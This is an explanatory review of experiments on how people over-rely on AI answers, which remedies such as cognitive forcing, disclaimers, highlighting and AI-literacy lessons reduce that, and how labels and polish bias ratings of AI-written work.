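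## What reduces overreliance, and at what cost?

Several remedies lead people to accept fewer wrong answers from AI, but few clearly make people's final answers more accurate. Some also lead people to reject right answers, and most take extra time. The most promising remedies help people check a particular answer. General warnings to be careful often do little, or make people reject right answers too.

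### When rejecting more answers lowers accuracy

For questions with one right answer, a remedy changes final accuracy by

p × W × s − (1 − p) × R

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, W is the increase in how often people reject wrong answers, s is how often they then find the right answer, and R is the increase in how often they reject right answers.

Suppose a remedy makes people reject 20 percentage points more of an AI's wrong answers and 5 points more of its right ones. Suppose also that they correct half of the wrong answers they reject, and that whenever they reject a right answer, they end up with a wrong one. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, as in many experiments, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If only a tenth are wrong, accuracy falls by 3.5 points. The remedy breaks even when a third are wrong. A remedy can therefore improve accuracy in an experiment but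 reduce it in ordinary use, where the AI is wrong less often, unless people respond differently to a more accurate AI.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with a simulated AI. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, and the AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

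| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The designs made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. A 19-point gain on the questions the AI got wrong, which were a quarter of the total, should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, although the estimate is rough because the percentages are adjusted averages. The three designs didn't differ measurably from one another.

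People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that picks the design its users say they prefer might therefore pick one that encourages overreliance.

The paper concludes that forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence that it helped them more than others is thin. Among them, acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. But both groups became clearly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points respectively. Only the people with a high need for cognition clearly trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

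Forcing has had less success with longer text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with a plan and a draft produced by GPT-4o. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict on the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another picked the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

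The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance only in comparison with the "what if" questions, although the abstract reports that they reduced it most effectively. Neither type made a measurable difference compared with having no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers found that people who answered the questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who had no questions (odds ratio 0.45). The paper doesn't explain this reversal. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, but it didn't measurably improve their judgements.

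Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may still be useful with current systems, since doctors in the skin study deferred less to the AI when they answered first. But people who have committed to a wrong answer often keep it, so answering first can replace overreliance with underreliance.

### Warnings that appear on every answer

Chatbots often display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice can inform someone who didn't know this, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows why:

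odds of error after a warning = odds of error before × (chance of a warning on a wrong answer ÷ chance of a warning on a right answer)

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, an answer with the warning is still 10% likely to be wrong. If the warning instead appeared on 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an answer with it would be about 31% likely to be wrong and an answer without it about 3%, so readers would know which answers to check most carefully.

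Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a constant warning in a randomized trial with 186 medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. Half of the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

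The trial doesn't measure overreliance, because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the advice wasn't wrong. The students also rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to lower that rate. The estimate is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from less than half the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than two and a half times the odds.

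Stronger calls for scepticism may do harm. The research centre TRR 318 describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Blanchard and colleagues' review describes another study in which a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't measurably reduce the influence of particular false claims.

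### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a constant disclaimer with two other remedies. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They all answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

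One group saw a reminder to verify the information. Another saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability when it wrote them. A third saw the advice with the final answer removed, so they had to work it out from the reasoning. The table shows what people did when the advice on a logic question differed from their first answer.

| Logic questions | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
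|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer removed | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and removing the answer clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, though those increases could have been due to chance. None of the three remedies measurably changed final accuracy.

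Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice. People who saw it accepted right advice about 1.6 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary advice. The disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it can't have shown people which advice was wrong. If the effect is real, it probably came from people checking the reasoning themselves. But the evidence for the effect comes from two questions and one of many statistical tests, and the effect didn't appear in the bean task.

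Highlighting should in principle do better, because it points to particular passages. But a model's uncertainty can be about how to word a correct claim, and it can also state a false claim fluently. A reader who takes a highlighted word for a doubtful fact may therefore check the wrong part. Participants who saw highlighting took longer over the advice than people given ordinary advice, and rated it less accurate and less helpful. Bo and colleagues suggest that they may have found the highlighting too confusing to use well. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, highlighting did reduce overreliance when people searched for information.

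Removing the answer had the clearest drawback in the bean task. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw an ordinary recommendation. Some may have decided that working out the recommended number wasn't worth the effort.

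### Sources and second opinions

In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, links to mostly accurate pages did better. Combining their effects on right and wrong answers gives a gain in accuracy of about 6 points.

Being able to look things up isn't enough to prevent overreliance, which persisted when Yazan and colleagues let participants use any source they liked. People who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Disagreement between the two AI systems may have alerted people to errors, but participants chose whether to consult a second system, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Two systems can also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

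People may also benefit from knowing where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading about an AI's typical failures helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three types of task. Unlike a general warning, such a description gives people a reason to check some answers more closely than others.

### Teaching people about AI

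A short lesson can make people more suspicious of AI answers without making them better at judging them. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. All the students then attempted eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

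| | Accepted wrong recommendations | Rejected right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| AI-literacy text | 48.7% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejecting correct recommendations was statistically clear. The experiment had too few students to rule out a useful fall in overreliance, and the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The paper also cites two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, though neither involved a language model.

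Students who rejected a wrong recommendation then chose the right answer from the four remaining options only 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If this rate was the same in both groups, the lesson lowered accuracy from about 48% to 40%, while a student who copied every recommendation would have scored 50%. The design exaggerates the loss because students who rejected ChatGPT's answer couldn't return to it, even when it was right.

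Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

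Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts too (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could have been due to chance. After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the other pupils. They were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

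These results are encouraging, but they are more about prompts than about whether pupils accept wrong answers. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The two-day gap was too short to show whether the habits last.

### When people and AI do worse together

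Many systems rely on a person to catch the AI's errors, in the hope that the two will do better together than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

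People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but people's involvement lowered performance when the AI was more accurate. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

In the experiments on remedies, people also did better with AI than alone, but not as well as they could have. In the meal task, people with AI found the right ingredient about 57% of the time, compared with 42% for people alone and 75% for the AI. On the logic questions, people got 36.0% right at first and 46.1% after seeing advice that was right half of the time. They would have got 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it.

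The meta-analysis covers studies published up to June 2023, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. In a more recent pooled analysis, Berger and colleagues found that people are reluctant to abandon a wrong first answer, which may explain some of the losses. If the AI is usually better than the person, a remedy that makes people reject more of its answers will probably add to these losses. Forcing makes more sense when the person is good at the task alone, or when accepting a wrong answer would do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

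### The remedies compared

The table compares results with each remedy to results from a group without it. The experiments used different tasks and error rates, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. The row on payment and feedback comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

| Remedy | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Final accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (meals) | 64% → 48% | Probably rose slightly | No measurable change | System seemed more complex; one version added a 30-second wait |
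| Questions about the AI's plan (writing) | No measurable change | No measurable change | Not measured | An extra step, but no measurable rise in workload |
| Constant disclaimer (logic) | 56% → 44%, borderline | 34% → 29%, could be chance | No measurable change | Almost no extra time |
| Highlighting (logic) | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48%, could be chance | No measurable change | More time and lower user ratings |
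| Final answer removed (logic) | 56% → 37% | 34% → 42%, could be chance | No measurable change | Much more time |
| Short AI-literacy text (maths) | 56% → 49%, could be chance | 19% → 37% | About 8 points lower, by calculation | About 3 more minutes of reading |
| Two-hour workshop (science) | Not measured | Not measured | Modestly higher | Two hours of class time |
| Links to accurate sources (facts) | About 8 points lower | About 4 points lower | About 6 points higher, by calculation | Time to open and read them |
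| Payment and immediate feedback (puzzles) | 80% → 58% | 12% → 8% | Higher | Money, and someone who already knows the right answer |

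## Do people rate AI-written work more highly?

Readers who don't know who wrote a text often rate AI-written work as highly as human work, or higher. Readers usually rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Human work has also received higher ratings than AI work, for example on difficult questions about drug treatment. Few of the experiments checked whether the highly rated work was correct, so most can't show whether it deserved its ratings.

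### Three comparisons

People often confuse three kinds of experiment:

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written and human-written text | The text and its source | Which text readers prefer |
| AI-assisted and unassisted work | Whether the writer had an AI tool | How the tool changes the ratings that people's work receives |
| The same text under different labels | What readers believe about the source | How much that belief changes ratings |

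Professionals who get better grades with a chatbot may have improved its drafts, so their grades don't show that the chatbot writes better than they do. When readers mark a text down after learning that an AI wrote it, the lower rating doesn't show that the text is worse than a human's.

A fair comparison of texts requires blind grading, in which graders don't know who or what wrote each one. Removing the labels often seems to be enough to blind them. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025), human raters classified texts by five degrees of AI involvement, from none to complete. They were right 19% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated pairs of moral arguments, and only 2.5% then guessed that an AI had written some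 of them. Readers may be more suspicious now that AI-written text is common.

### Professional writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report an early 2023 trial of AI-assisted work. In the trial, 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, the researchers gave half of the participants access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing how the writers had produced it.

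Access to ChatGPT raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations and cut the average time by 40%. If grades in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen piece from the ChatGPT group would outscore one from the other group about 62% of the time. Graders often disagreed about individual pieces, and the correlation between their grades for the same work was only 0.44.

Grades rose by similar amounts for writing quality, content quality and originality. The work may have improved in all three, but clear prose may also have led graders to score content and originality higher, which psychologists call a halo effect.

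People with ChatGPT added little to its text. A third of them said they had submitted its first output unedited. Those who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and longer editing times weren't associated with higher grades. Graders scored raw ChatGPT output as highly as the work of people who had used ChatGPT. The trial of AI-assisted work therefore came close to comparing ChatGPT's writing with people's.

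### Answers to medical questions

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers. For each question, three health professionals from a team of five compared ChatGPT's answer with the physician's, without labels, and rated both for quality of information and empathy on five-point scales.

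| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Information rated good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Rated empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |

All five evaluators co-authored the paper, so they were not ideal judges. They knew that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and the difference in length could have shown them which one. The physicians were volunteers writing short replies to strangers, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors answer their own patients.

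Evaluators can also prefer one answer while rating the information in another more highly. One person had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, but on average they rated the physician's information higher (4.67 versus 4.33 out of 5). The physician had listed the symptoms that would call for a trip to the emergency room. ChatGPT gave a similar list with more explanation and reassurance, and scored much higher for empathy.

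*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) reports a replication with a larger sample of online readers, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. When the researchers coded the content of the answers, they found that the chatbot's offered more validation, more emotional and medical information, and more encouragement to follow up. Readers may therefore have been responding to real differences in the text, though these features don't show whether the medical advice was right.

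Physicians did better than ChatGPT on harder questions. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared their answers to complex questions about drug treatment, most of which came from other physicians. Evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers markedly lower and were 3 to 8 times as likely to find factual errors in them.

The paper suggests that ChatGPT may handle lay questions but struggle at a professional level. That fits both sets of results, but the studies also differed in what evaluators looked for. Ayers and colleagues asked for an overall judgement of the information, while the evaluators of the drug advice also identified wrong statements. An answer containing a confidently stated mistake could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

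### Exam scripts and poems

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to psychology modules at the University of Reading in summer 2023, using accounts for 33 invented students. Academic staff and trained PhD students, who did not know they were part of an experiment, marked the scripts anonymously alongside 1,134 real ones on the university's usual percentage scale.

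The markers raised no concerns about 94% of the AI scripts. On average, the AI scripts scored a little more than 5 percentage points higher than the students' work, or just over half a degree classification. Only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI script. In the final-year module, though, the AI scripts tended to score lower than the students' essays. This might mean GPT-4 struggled with more advanced work, but that module had only three AI scripts.

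The comparison with human work is imperfect. Students took these exams at home, and Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some used AI themselves. If so, the "human" scripts included AI-assisted and even AI-written work. The grade comparison also excluded the four scripts that markers had flagged, which could have raised the AI average slightly.

Poems have no correct answer, so researchers may want to measure how much readers enjoy them. In 2024, Porter and Machery asked people whether ChatGPT or a famous poet had written each of a set of poems, and in a second experiment asked how much people liked the poems. People did slightly worse than chance at identifying the source and rated the AI poems more favourably. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, judged ChatGPT's poems much more harshly, but he knew which poems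 were ChatGPT's, so his assessment wasn't blind. The participants' preference doesn't refute him, though, because people can like a badly made poem.

All of these results depend on the model. Noy and Zhang used GPT-3.5, as did Ayers and colleagues, while Scarfe and colleagues used GPT-4. Newer models may write better and make fewer errors, so AI work could now get higher ratings and deserve them more often.

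### Changing only the label

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of labels by swapping them on the same pairs of texts. The texts were Wikipedia introductions and AI rewordings of them, news summaries, and persuasive paragraphs. Online workers chose the better text in each pair. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" the wrong way round.

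*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used the same design for literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain version of the story in the same styles. Each of 556 participants saw five pairs and chose the text that better matched the style.

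The table shows how often people chose the AI's text. When it carried the "human" label, the human's text carried the "AI" label.

| | AI text labelled AI | No labels | AI text labelled human | Average of the two labelled conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 35.2% | 51.2% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| Summaries | 39.2% | 55.0% | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 51.1% | 68.4% | 52.4% |
| Literary style | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

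Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's text for every kind of writing. With labels, their preferences shifted towards whichever text they thought was human. Swapping the labels changed the AI text's share of preferences by 13.7 percentage points for literary style and by 32 to 37 points for the other kinds of writing.

Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the "human" label as "over 30%", but this is a relative change. With rewordings, for example, correct labels raised the human text's share from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of 16 percentage points.

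Both experiments have weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues asked workers in the unlabelled condition to guess which text was human before choosing the better one, so these workers were already thinking about AI, and their guesses may have influenced their choices. In the literary experiment, the human label named Queneau and his translator, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for a published author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only language models judged the texts. Still, Zhu and colleagues found the larger effect using plain labels, so the effect doesn't depend on a famous name.

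### Disclosing how a writer used AI

In practice, disclosures often say that a person wrote something with AI's help. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, tested how such statements affect ratings of 407 short essays and stories. Some writers had worked alone, some had used ChatGPT only to edit, and some had started from a ChatGPT draft. Another 786 people each rated six pieces from 1 to 5 stars, and about half of them learned how the writer had used ChatGPT.

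| How the writer used ChatGPT | Effect of disclosure on essays | Effect of disclosure on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No clear change | No clear change |
| For editing | No clear change | Lower ratings |
| For the first draft | Lower ratings | Lower ratings |

Disclosing that ChatGPT had drafted an essay lowered its ratings modestly, by 0.32 stars among people who were confident in their own writing and by 0.23 among the others. The drop was 0.39 stars among people who knew little about ChatGPT.

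Disclosure also made raters disagree more about essays that ChatGPT had drafted and stories it had edited, so a writer who discloses AI use gets a rating that depends more on who reads the work. When raters knew how the writers had worked, fewer of the highest-rated tenth of essays were ones ChatGPT had drafted. There was no such change for stories.

When raters weren't told about AI use, they rated pieces drafted by ChatGPT higher than those people wrote alone. Li and colleagues note that the ChatGPT-drafted pieces might keep some of this advantage even after disclosure. But writers chose how to work, and those who chose ChatGPT may have differed from the others, so the experiment can't show how much its drafts improved the writing. It does give a fair estimate of the effect of disclosure, because raters were randomly assigned.

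### How a reader can prefer AI text and still mark it down

Readers' ratings can depend on both the text and its label. Suppose an AI's text is slightly clearer than a human's, but readers expect human writing to be better. They could rate the AI text slightly higher when neither is labelled, yet prefer the human text when both are correctly labelled, because their expectation outweighs the small difference in clarity.

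The results fit this account well. Averaging the two labelled conditions cancels most of the label's effect, because each text carries the favoured label once. In all four rows of the table, that average is within 3 points of the result without labels. So the label seems to have added a separate preference without changing the small preference for the AI's text. No participant judged the same pair both with and without labels, but Haverals and Martin assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes.

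Readers might also look harder for faults when they know an AI wrote something, and find real ones. That could explain some of the disclosure effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, where all the labels were true. It can't fully explain the label-swapping results, because people also judged human-written text less favorably when it carried the AI label.

There are several possible reasons for preferring the human label:

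- **Accuracy:** people may expect AI to make things up. Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of their AI texts and noticed no invented content, but their participants couldn't know that.
- **Effort:** people may give writers less credit for work that ChatGPT did. Raters in the disclosure experiment also decided which writers to shortlist for a bonus, so they may have mixed up how good a piece was with what its writer deserved.
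- **Pride:** people may not want to admit that a machine writes well. Zhu and colleagues suspect this, and the larger drop among confident writers is compatible with it, but neither experiment tested it directly.

Whether these reactions are mistakes depends on what people are asked to judge. A paragraph's source is irrelevant to how easy it is to read, but someone might reasonably value kind words more if they believe a person meant them. In the replication with patients' questions, people rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers that they thought came from a physician.

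Language models were more sensitive to labels than people were. Haverals and Martin gave the same literary task to 13 models, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 34.3 points. In a further experiment, the models explained their choices. When both explanations for a pair discussed whether the texts followed the rules of the style, they used that criterion to favor different texts in about 30% of cases, compared with only 9% when both discussed clarity. People may also adjust their reasons to fit a label, but the human participants gave no reasons.

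### When AI-assisted work is better

The simplest explanation for higher blind ratings is that the work is better. ChatGPT is good at clear, generic prose, and the tasks in Noy and Zhang's trial required that kind of writing. People who had scored poorly on the first task gained the most from ChatGPT, which is what we would expect if it helps weaker writers. Some of the writers also seem to have thought ChatGPT could improve their work. When the researchers showed a subset of participants their first piece again, 19% replaced it with ChatGPT's version and another 17% used ChatGPT to edit it.

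Longer answers can also be better. A frightened patient may learn more from 211 words than from 52, and a longer answer has room for both the warning signs and some reassurance. But Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length makes answers more convincing even when it adds no accuracy. Zhu and colleagues asked the models to match the length of the human texts, so their results hint at how length affects people's choices. AI rewordings and persuasive paragraphs were slightly shorter than the human versions, and people were almost evenly split. AI summaries were about a fifth longer (44 words compared with 36), and people chose them 55% of the time. This pattern may be a coincidence, since the experiments covered only three kinds of writing.

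Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks didn't require precise factual accuracy, because they thought this would make the tasks artificial or the fact-checking too expensive. Their results are good evidence that ChatGPT helped people produce writing that professionals rated more highly, but they don't show whether it would help with a report whose figures have to be right.

### Separating earned from unearned ratings

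AI-written work deserves higher ratings if they come from the qualities graders set out to judge. To measure how much of a rating difference is deserved, researchers need blind grades and an independent check of the same work.

Suppose 80 of 100 AI-assisted reports are correct, compared with 60 of 100 unassisted ones. If graders give every correct report 5.5 out of 7 and every flawed one 4.5, the AI-assisted reports average 5.3 and the others 5.1. That difference of 0.2 is due to the AI-assisted reports being correct more often. If graders instead give the flawed AI-assisted reports 5.5 as well, the difference doubles to 0.4, and half of it comes from errors they failed to penalise. The averages alone wouldn't show how much of the difference came from those errors.

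Noy and Zhang had the work graded blind but did not check its facts. Ayers and colleagues had no independent standard of quality, so they averaged their evaluators' opinions. Scarfe and colleagues relied on ordinary exam marking, in which a marker who missed an invented reference would also have given too high a mark. The comparison of drug advice comes closer to having an independent standard, since its evaluators counted factual errors as well as rating quality, and both measures favoured the physicians. But the error count is not fully independent, because the same evaluators may have missed some errors.

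The clearest check is one of the literary exercises, a story that must not contain the letter "e". Wright's version follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Most of the 64 people who saw labels chose Wright's version as the better match for the style, but 18 chose GPT-4's, even though they could have found its errors by looking for a single letter. Thinking that a human had written GPT-4's version did not make people more likely to choose it. Of those who thought so, 6 of 33 chose it, compared with 12 of 31 who saw the correct labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

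## How can flawed work get a high grade?

A grade usually reflects how good the work looks as well as whether it is right. AI can make work look better while adding errors, so flawed work can earn a higher grade than correct work. In an experiment with management consultants, those who used GPT-4 reached the right answer less often than those who worked without it, yet graders found their recommendations more coherent.

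### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The researchers released a first version that September. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, even though people find them equally hard.

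About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could help with. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond its ability. The head of a fictional clothing company wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in. The consultants received a financial spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. They wrote 500 to 750 words naming a brand, giving reasons and suggesting ways to improve it. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Someone who just pasted the material into GPT-4 would get the wrong brand.

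Each note received two scores. The correctness score recorded only whether the note recommended the right brand. For the coherence score, BCG consultants and business students rated the quality of the recommendation on a ten-point scale.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
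| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points, a relative fall of about 23%. The abstract reports instead that consultants with AI were 19% less likely to be correct. Consultants who also received a guide to writing prompts got the fewest right answers and the highest coherence scores. Their differences from the group with GPT-4 alone could be due to chance, so the guide may not have done any harm.

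Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a retrospective on the experiment, attributes the wrong answers to overreliance. This is plausible, since most consultants could solve the case without help. But most of those with GPT-4 also found the right brand, so they can't all have copied its answer. Some of those who chose the wrong brand may have stopped reading the interviews sooner because they already had a good draft.

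The graders may have been right to give the higher coherence scores. Consultants had to suggest improvements for whichever brand they chose, and a note can make a sensible plan for the wrong brand. The averages also don't prove that the wrong notes scored well. In the group with the guide, 40% of the notes were wrong. If those notes had averaged only 5.86, the same as the group without AI, the correct ones would have needed to average 8.3 for the group to average 7.33, which is high but possible. Even so, a manager who ranked the three groups by coherence alone would have put them in the reverse order of their accuracy.

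These results apply to GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. A newer model may well notice the details in the interviews, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected the range of tasks AI can do well to keep changing. Harvard Business School calls the findings still foundational but doesn't report a repeat of the experiment with a newer model. The 19-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of what today's consultants would lose. When a better model gets a task wrong, its answer can still be coherent.

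### A simple model of a grade

A short formula shows how polish can make up for mistakes:

G = aC + bS + error

G is the grade, C is the correctness of the work and S is its polish. The weights a and b measure how much correctness and polish affect the grade, and the error term covers random influences such as the grader's tiredness or haste.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5, and that AI takes 1 point of correctness from a report but adds 3 points of polish. The expected grade then changes by

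(1 × −1) + (0.5 × 3) = +0.5

The report is worse but scores half a point more. With these weights, 2 points of polish cancel 1 point of correctness.

Graders are often reasonable to give some weight to polish. For example, a company hiring a copywriter should care about style. That weight becomes a bias when people use the grade to decide whether the work is correct.

The consulting results show how much the choice of weights can matter. If BCG had added 5 points to the coherence score of every note that named the right brand, both AI groups would have come out ahead. The group with GPT-4 would have averaged 10.4 out of 15 and the group with the guide 10.3, compared with 10.1 for the group without AI. The group without AI would have beaten both only if the right brand were worth more than 7.5 points. A marking scheme with 10 points for coherence and 5 for the answer doesn't look absurd, though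 many people would say that a recommendation to invest in the wrong brand deserves a much larger penalty.

### Why more graders don't help

Researchers often have several people grade each piece of work and average the results. This reduces random error, because one grader's bad mood and another's good mood tend to cancel out. If each grader's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of n independent graders has an error of

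2 ÷ √n

With 16 graders, that is half a point. But if every grader gives polish a weight of 0.5, their average does too. If some graders are more easily impressed by polish than others, the average moves towards the typical weight, which is still above zero.

Adding graders can even make the wrong result more certain. For example, one report might be less correct than another but polished enough that its expected grade is half a point higher. The table shows how often the less correct report would get the higher average grade, assuming that random errors follow a bell curve.

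| Graders for each report | Chance that the flawed report scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 16 | 76% |
| 100 | 96% |

With one grader, the better report has a fair chance of winning by luck. With 100, it almost always loses.

Agreement between graders doesn't show that their grades are right either. In the shoe tasks at BCG, three business students graded each answer, and some were much harsher than others, with average scores from 4.0 to 7.1. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, single grades averaged 0.34. By a standard formula, this rises to about 0.61 for the average of three graders and about 0.84 for the average of ten. A higher figure means that another panel of similar people would give similar grades, but that could happen because every panel liked the same confident prose.

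### When polish passes for accuracy

Asking graders to score correctness separately may not remove the influence of good writing, which can raise that score too through a halo effect. A grader who means to report only correctness, C, may actually report C + hS, where S is the quality of the writing and h is the strength of the halo effect.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how people judge language-model outputs that vary in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived, and people preferred the more assertive outputs. If one model's answers sound more confident than another's, comparing the errors people find in them may therefore partly measure tone. The paper also found that overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies, so people can notice a factual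 error and still barely mark the answer down.

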